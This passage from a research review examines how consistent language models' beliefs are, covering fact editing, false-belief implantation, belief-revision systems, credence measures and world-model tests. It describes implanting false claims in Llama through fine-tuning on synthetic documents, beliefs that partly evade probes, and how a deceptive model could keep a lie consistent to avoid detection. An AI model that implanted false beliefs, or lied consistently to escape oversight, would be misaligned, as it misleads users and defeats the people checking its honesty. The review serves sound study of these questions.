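Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions that relied on facts the model had known beforehand. They tested three editing methods on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, and average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. The easiest questions raise this average, since accuracy on alternative names was at least 86.8% in every setting. These are the scores on the harder questions for GPT-2 XL, the smallest model, in percent:

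| Question type | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| New fact as the first of two steps | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| New fact as the second of two steps | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

To check whether the low scores meant that the models could not draw the implications at all, the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME, averaged over the three parts of the benchmark. That model could evidently draw many of the implications when the fact was in its prompt, just as GPT-3 could reverse facts in its prompt. The edit had changed one answer without connecting the new fact to the rest of what the model had learned.

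In a sample of LLaMA's failures after facts were edited with ROME, only about a fifth repeated the answer from before the edit. In the rest, the model avoided answering or gave another wrong or irrelevant answer.

### Implanting a fact with many documents

Training a model on many documents can connect a new fact to others more thoroughly than editing the model's weights directly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They compared this with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, a recent weight-editing method.

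One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model used the claim without being reminded of it, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. These tasks resemble Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella test. Models trained on the documents or given the prompt usually passed, while models edited with AlphaEdit did not. However, the documents described in detail a world where the claim was true, including some of its consequences, so the model may have learned part of this behaviour directly from them.

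Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them to question what they had learned, or by having another model argue against the claim over several turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually defended it. Claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. For example, training on a false law of gravity created a new inconsistency, because the model used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

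Trained probes gave a less clear result. Probes fitted to general knowledge usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, whether the researchers had introduced the claim with documents or only a prompt. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true even though the model abandons it under pressure.

The researchers also trained probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods in a smaller Llama model. The probes caught most of these falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted with documents. Detection doesn't prove that a model disbelieves a claim, because the probes may have relied on quirks of the machine-written text, such as its frequent expressions of surprise.

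*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid a separate training run for each claim. One round of fine-tuning on many claims taught a model to treat any text inside a special marker in its prompt as fact. This method came close to document training on some tests and fell short on others. To the extent that it works, changing the prompt can change which facts the model appears to believe.

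### Reconciling answers outside the model

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and corrects its answers afterwards. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores the answers of Macaw, a question-answering model, in a separate memory. Each entry has a sentence, a verdict of true or false, and a weight based on the model's confidence. The system also has weighted rules, such as that dogs have tails. A program called a constraint solver then searches for the set of verdicts that minimizes the combined weight of the verdicts changed and the rules broken.

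Macaw, for example, accepted that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. Suppose it is 90% confident that a pine is a tree, 60% that it is a plant, and 70% that it is a vertebrate. One rule says that every tree is a plant, and another that no plant is a vertebrate. Each rule has a weight of 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Change | Cost of changed verdicts | Cost of broken rules | Total |
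|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Reject "vertebrate" | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Reject "plant" | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Reject "plant" and "tree" | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The solver correctly rejects "vertebrate". Without the statement about trees, it would have rejected "plant" instead, for a penalty of only 0.6. The outcome therefore depends on which other questions someone has asked. The solver can also make a correct answer wrong. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because several weak rules, about having a tail and catching mice, together outweighed it.

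Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. The solver raised implication consistency, measured over all the rules, from 72.5% to 96.0%. It also raised accuracy from 69.3 to 85.8, measured by F1, which combines the share of true statements the system accepts with the share of its accepted statements that are true. Giving the model related stored answers before each question helped less on its own, but using both methods gave the highest accuracy, 86.6.

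These gains probably overstate what the system would achieve elsewhere. People labelled only some of the test statements, and the researchers derived the other labels from the same rules the solver used. Macaw's errors also suited the method. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The false ones included "A poodle is a bathroom". Rules about what a dog can't also be are good at catching errors of this kind.

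BeliefBank makes the combined system more consistent, but Macaw itself doesn't change. Macaw will still answer yes if asked directly whether a pine is a vertebrate. The corrected answer comes partly from rules that people supplied, so it can't show what Macaw represents about pines.

### What a corrected answer reveals

A successful correction doesn't show that a model had a stable answer all along. Hase and colleagues concluded that an edit can create a fairly consistent belief where there was none. On zsRE, edited answers became consistent regardless of how consistent they had been before. On Wikidata5m, paraphrase consistency after an edit was 90.1% for facts on which the model's answers had all agreed beforehand, and 77.1% for facts on which no two answers had agreed.

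This is unsurprising for editing and document training, because both give the model the answer. Paraphrase training is more informative when it corrects answers about facts it didn't include, as it did on ParaRel's test relations and on PopQA. Those correct answers must have come from something already in the model, though not necessarily a settled view.

A model might tend to give Amsterdam as Adriaan Pauw's birthplace under half the wordings of the question and Luxembourg under the rest. Training it to be consistent could make it answer Amsterdam under all of them, and its answers would then look just like those of a model that had tended to answer Amsterdam from the start.

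## Why contradictory answers leave the model's world model uncertain

A model that divides its answers about Adriaan Pauw's birthplace between Amsterdam and Luxembourg is a problem even if nobody tries to correct it. Researchers usually work out what a model takes the world to be like from its answers, and these answers point to two different worlds. As an argument, the problem looks like this:

1. Researchers infer a model's world model from its answers.
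2. The model gives incompatible answers to equivalent questions.
3. No wording has a better claim than the others to bring out the world model.
4. Therefore, the answers alone do not select one world model.

Statisticians call this an identification problem, which means that the data fit more than one account of what produced them. The model may still have a world model, and its answers may still be evidence about it. The argument applies to one fact at a time, since a model can contradict itself about Pauw but never about the capital of France.

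### Whether the premises hold

Besides a model's answers, trained probes can also provide evidence, but they don't show what the model relies on. Some researchers also think that behaviour ultimately determines what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, hold that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. On this view, an internal representation might be enough for a belief, but a system could also have the belief without one. Philosophers who think a belief requires an internal structure with matching content would give probes more weight.

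Raw inconsistency scores overstate how often models give incompatible answers. Some paraphrases differ in meaning, and some answers differ only because of random sampling or because the model gives two answers nearly equal probability.

Other contradictions can't be explained this way. On Arcuschin and colleagues' questions about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro, Gemini 2.5 Flash said yes to one question at most 1% of the time and to its reverse 37% of the time. The two figures should add up to about 100%.

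The easiest premise to dispute is that no wording is a better guide to the model's world model than any other. "Pauw is native to ___" is plainly a worse question than "Pauw was born in ___". Choosing between two clear wordings is harder. A researcher could define one wording's answers as the model's view, or look for the wording whose answers best predict the model's other answers.

### A formula for degree of belief

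In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) choose by definition which wording to use when measuring a model's credence in a statement p, meaning how strongly it believes p. They want to measure this using only the probabilities the model gives to the next words.

They start with the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?" This is too low, because the model might also agree by saying "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of every reply that expresses assent. The total is still too low, because some of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question, such as "As an AI language model I cannot address issues of this nature". They therefore ignore these replies and compare assent only with dissent:

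credence in p = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

Suppose a model is asked "Is it the case that Adriaan Pauw was born in Amsterdam?" and gives a probability of 54% to replies that assent, 18% to replies that dissent and 28% to everything else. Its credence is 0.54 ÷ 0.72, or 75%. A researcher can approximate this by counting only "yes" and "no".

The formula replaces a contradiction with a difference of degree, but the result still depends on the wording. If the model answers "Is Adriaan Pauw a native of Amsterdam?" with 27% assent and 45% dissent, the formula gives a credence of 37.5%. Hofweber and colleagues avoid getting two credences by always asking "Is it the case that". They prefer this wording because it works for any statement, but they offer no evidence that it brings out a model's view better than other wordings do.

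The formula also doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are consistent with each other. The credences in p and "not p" come from separate questions, so they can add up to more than 100%. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow for this. They still attribute credences to such a model but consider it less rational.

### Whether models ought to be consistent

Hofweber and colleagues mainly ask whether standards of consistency apply to language models at all. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't has made a mistake, but a toaster can't make this mistake because nobody could sensibly require it to be rational.

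They argue that a model that has only been pretrained is generally like the toaster in this respect. A belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state of a pretrained model is defective only if it leads to bad predictions of text. A false but simple picture of the world might predict the text more efficiently than a true one. On this account, a pretrained model could have an accurate world model and still have no beliefs.

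Training text contradicts itself, so a model that learned it faithfully could be expected to contradict itself too. People, by contrast, learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even when the evidence about it conflicts.

Further training can change this if it rewards truthful answers. The function of the model's internal states is then to be true, and two contradictory states can't both fulfill it. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false.

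For degrees of belief, they use an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, which takes the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it, and adds up the results. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that Pauw was born in Amsterdam and 0.6 that he was not. Lowering both by 0.15 makes them add up to one and improves the score whatever the truth is:

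| Credences in p and "not p" | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible case. If a model's credences are meant to be accurate, they should therefore be coherent.

Most models that people use have had both kinds of training, which makes their contradictions hard to diagnose. A model may contradict itself because it failed to be rational or because it accurately learned contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues think that the only way to separate these causes is to control how consistent the training text is. In a companion study, they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose consistency they controlled. The model's probabilities appeared to reflect how incoherent the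 text was, so at least some inconsistency can come from the data.

### Four explanations of the same answers

Suppose a model gives these (invented) answers, and always gives the same answer to the same prompt:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Was Adriaan Pauw born in Amsterdam? | Yes |
| Was Amsterdam the city Adriaan Pauw was born in? | Yes |
| Is it true that Adriaan Pauw was born in Amsterdam? | Yes |
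| Is Adriaan Pauw a native of Amsterdam? | No |
| Does Adriaan Pauw come from Amsterdam originally? | No |

The model may have no settled representation of where Pauw was born. If so, each answer depends on the wording of the question, and trivial punctuation changes should reverse some answers. Related questions, such as which province he was born in, should not particularly favour answers consistent with Amsterdam. Hofweber and colleagues give a reason to expect this in pretrained models, although they claim that such models lack beliefs, not that their representations are disorganised. Hase and colleagues came closer to this explanation when they concluded that an edit can create a belief where there was none.

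Alternatively, the model may represent Pauw as born in Amsterdam but have a noisy read-out that sometimes produces the wrong answer. It should then answer yes to most new wordings of the question, and most of its answers to related questions should fit Amsterdam. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) defend a version of this explanation for highly capable models. Laubrock's finding that some models represented negated statements correctly but answered them badly also supports it.

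The model may instead have stored separate fragments. The fragment it uses for questions containing "born in" connects Pauw with Amsterdam, while the one it uses for "native" or "originally" doesn't. If so, the "no" answers should be as stable as the "yes" answers, and changing one fragment should leave the other unaffected. Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence that models store a fact and its reversal separately fits this explanation, though they didn't study paraphrases. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found a fragmented world model in a network trained on the board game Othello.

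Finally, the model may be imitating different speakers. Perhaps encyclopaedias place Pauw's birth in Amsterdam, some family-history websites place it elsewhere, and "a native of" sounds more like the websites. If so, cues about the speaker should matter more than the exact wording. The answers should agree if a researcher puts all five questions into an encyclopaedia article. The model's answers about other facts that the two sources dispute should also change with these cues.

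Farquhar and colleagues suggest that models probably represent the beliefs of the different people whose writing they predict. Smith and colleagues describe models that readily play roles. Neither group claims that imitation generally explains contradictions between paraphrases.

These explanations lead to different conclusions about the world model. If the read-out is noisy, the model has a world model in which Pauw was born in Amsterdam. If the model is imitating speakers, it may represent who claims what about Pauw without representing any of the claims as true. The five answers fit all four explanations, and different explanations may be right for different facts.

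### What a majority of answers shows

If the read-out is noisy, it seems natural to go with the majority. Suppose a researcher initially considers it equally likely that the model's view is yes or no. Suppose also that each answer has a 30% chance of misreporting that view, independently of the others. The probability of getting these three yes answers and two no answers is then:

- 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.03087 if the model's view is yes
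- 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.01323 if its view is no

The probability that the model's view is yes is therefore:

0.03087 ÷ (0.03087 + 0.01323) = 70%

The researcher would have reached the same probability from a single yes, because each no cancels out one yes. The probability is about the model's view, not about where Pauw was born.

On these assumptions, testing more wordings would quickly make us almost certain of the model's view. With 60 yes answers and 40 no answers, the odds that its view is yes would be about 23 million to one. That figure is unreliable because the errors are unlikely to be independent.

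In the table, all three questions that got a yes contain the words "born in". If a single association with that phrase produced all three answers, they count as one piece of evidence. That leaves one yes against two no answers, and the probability that the model's view is yes falls from 70% to 30%. If the two no answers also have a common cause, the probability is 50%.

A tendency to answer yes can have a similar effect even when the errors are independent. Suppose a model answers yes 90% of the time when its view is yes, and 50% of the time when its view is no. The average error rate is still 30%. But the same five answers now have a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.00729 if the view is yes and 0.5⁵ = 0.03125 if it is no. The probability that the view is yes is therefore only 19%.

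Errors on different paraphrases probably often share a cause. Many of ParaRel's patterns differ by a single word, so an association with the rest of the sentence could affect the answers to several at once. Answers can also agree for a reason other than knowing the fact, as when BERT copied "Nokia" from "Nokia N9" under most wordings. Asking the question a hundred times in the same words doesn't help, because an error caused by the wording will affect all hundred answers.

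### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested directly whether a single degree of belief can account for a model's answers to different questions. They used 500 cases from each of three areas:

- health profiles of people who might have chronic kidney disease
- transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf
- pairs of conditions from social science experiments, where the model had to predict which condition would produce the higher average result

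They gave nine models 16 separate prompts about each case. One asked for a probability as a number, and two asked the model to pick from a scale, such as "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen a patient. One of these left the decision rule open, while the other 12 expressed four rules in three ways each. For example, these three prompts all call for a yes if the probability of disease is at least 20%:

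- Screen the patient if the probability is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as costly as screening someone healthy.
- Decide whether to accept a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

The researchers assumed that for each case a model has one degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. They then assumed that z affects the answer to decision prompt j as follows:

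log[P(yes) ÷ P(no)] = αⱼ + βⱼ × log[z ÷ (1 − z)]

The slope βⱼ has to be positive, so a higher z always makes yes more likely. The offset αⱼ lets some prompts get more yes answers than others at the same z. The researchers estimated these values on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The scores were much lower for weaker models. Using two numbers per case instead of one made almost no difference, which is evidence against separate fragments in these tasks, at least if the fragments differed from case to case.

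For the best models, the answer to the prompt that asked for a numerical probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining prompts combined. Some wordings may therefore show a model's view better than others, but ranking them this way assumes that the model has a single view.

The fitted offsets make the result weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 30% but refuses the bet above, which it should accept at any risk over 20%. If it has the same bias against bets in general, the offset for that prompt accounts for the discrepancy, so one number still predicts the model's answers even though they contradict each other.

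Smolin and Wilder found such discrepancies. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form, while the strongest models showed little of this. In a stricter test, they used the threshold stated or implied in each prompt, with the same offset and slope for all prompts. They fitted the offset and slope on two of the three kinds of prompt, or two of the three areas, and predicted the answers in the third. The predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, accounting for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, so the separate offsets don't explain those models' results.

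The study's implications for stored facts are less clear. Every prompt contained the details of the case and asked the model to reason before answering, so a model could be consistent by working out a new judgement from the same evidence each time. A question about Pauw's birthplace contains no such evidence, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The prompts also differed mainly in what they asked the model to do, and Smolin and Wilder didn't test several ordinary paraphrases of each one.

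A further experiment suggests that a model's view can change while it reasons. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate passages of reasoning about a case, and the researchers drew five probability estimates after each passage. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the passages. Two contradictory answers may therefore both accurately report what the model had concluded, with no read-out error in either.

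### Good routes from an impossible map

Smolin and Wilder found coherent judgements in capable models, but other researchers have found that a model can perform well even when its world model is incoherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "east, north". The researchers had a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, which the networks never saw.

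On new journeys, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and trained probes could usually identify the current intersection from the activations. Vafa and colleagues used two tests to find out whether the networks had learned a coherent map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If the intersection or destination differs, the network should allow some continuation after one route but not the other. They counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every step in it a probability above 1%.

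The researchers trained separate networks on the shortest routes, on shortest routes with the street lengths slightly altered, and on random wanderings through the city. The results are in percent:

| Training routes | Equivalent routes treated alike | Real differences detected | Detected differences that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 5 | 24 | 37 |
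| Random | 50 | 100 | 99 |

Both tests are necessary. A network that allowed the same continuations everywhere would treat equivalent routes alike but, like ParaRel's constant-answer baseline, wouldn't distinguish between different situations. The network trained on random routes could tell different situations apart, but half the time it didn't treat two routes to the same situation as equivalent.

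Checking only whether each step is valid can miss all this. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

The researchers then tried to draw a map from the routes produced by the network trained on random journeys. They kept the real intersections and added new streets only when a route required them. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

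A network with an accurate map could still produce a strange drawing if it occasionally output the wrong turn. To test this, Vafa and colleagues added random errors to valid routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's routes, which is good evidence that independent read-out errors don't explain the strange drawing.

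The faulty maps also affected navigation. When the researchers forced a random detour at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%. With detours at 10% of turns, it fell to 8%. For the network trained on random routes, 97% of routes were still valid even when half the turns were detours, so an incoherent map can evidently be good enough for a fairly demanding task.

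The test of equivalent routes is very strict because a pair fails if a single continuation's probability is just above the 1% cutoff after one route and just below it after the other. The map comparison is more convincing because it uses the routes the network produced and doesn't depend on the cutoff.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. Two sets of clues are equivalent if they leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating, but it treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. Qwen 1.5 110B scored highest, at 53%, although the paper's text says no model exceeded 40%. All these models are at least two years old, so current ones may do better.

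### Legal moves and the board behind them

Balogh and Jelasity looked for similar failures in chess. They trained 24 small networks to predict moves, and those with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games. They then had programs play against each network, choosing legal moves that made an illegal reply as likely as possible. Every network made illegal moves, and most did so in nearly every game against at least one of the programs.

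A network trained on 16 million human games seemed more reliable, failing in just under 40% of games against the strongest program. The failure rate rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves. The network had apparently learned the rules well only for positions like those in its training data.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the positions of the pieces from the networks' activations. One of the programs chose moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. When this caused the network trained on human games to make an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the probe's board about four times out of five. In those cases, the activations contained the information that would have ruled out the move, but the network didn't use it.

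This is hard to reconcile with the idea of one world model with a noisy read-out. The board state the probe recovers is the more accurate representation, but if it has little effect on the moves, it doesn't explain the network's behaviour. These networks had only 86 million parameters and were trained only on chess moves, so language models may use their representations differently.

### Judging whether a model is deceptive

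A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false, so a researcher can't identify a model's lie without knowing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers can't yet test deception detectors properly because they lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive.

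Suppose a model tells one user that a chemical is dangerous and another that it is safe. If the process that turns its beliefs into answers is noisy, one of the answers may be a mistake. If the model has no settled view, neither answer contradicts what it believes. Both answers may be sincere if it has stored separate fragments of information about the chemical. If it is imitating different speakers, it may not believe either answer. The contradiction alone is therefore weak evidence of deception.

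Researchers often establish what a model believes in one context, assume it believes the same in another, and count any contradictory statement as a lie. Smith and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it then said it was Qwen. This answer would count as a lie because Gemini normally gives its real name. However, when they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually still said it was Qwen. After prompts from MASK, an honesty test that gives models fictional roles, the same request almost always made it give its real identity.

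Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. They considered whether Gemini was just following instructions, but found that telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Their conclusion is reasonable but not conclusively supported, since the evidence for the changed belief is more answers from the same model.

A model may also give a false answer because it is writing fiction. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice as if it were writing a story. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as a novelist writing the same scene wouldn't be.

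Smith and colleagues think that asking a question in several ways is often enough to establish what a model believes. This doesn't work if the model is keeping up a lie, because a competent liar gives the same false answer each time. Testing for consistency can therefore make a lying model look sincere and an honest model with no settled view look unreliable. Hofweber and colleagues' formula has the same limitation, and they say it applies only to the beliefs a model reveals in its answers.

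A person's actions can help show what they believe. Someone who says that a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it probably doesn't believe it is safe. A chatbot's only actions are its statements, and Smith and colleagues see no obvious way to decide which of two contradictory statements shows its real belief. It is also unclear what a model wants, if anything, which makes its beliefs harder to infer from its actions. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that use software tools, since their actions can contradict their statements, but warn that realistic behaviour also has more possible explanations.

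Smolin and Wilder's results are more encouraging for this kind of work. If a capable model's decisions about a patient consistently imply a high risk of disease but it reports a low risk, the mismatch would at least give researchers a reason to investigate. But their study didn't include models trying to deceive anyone, and a deceptive model might adjust its decisions to match its false report.
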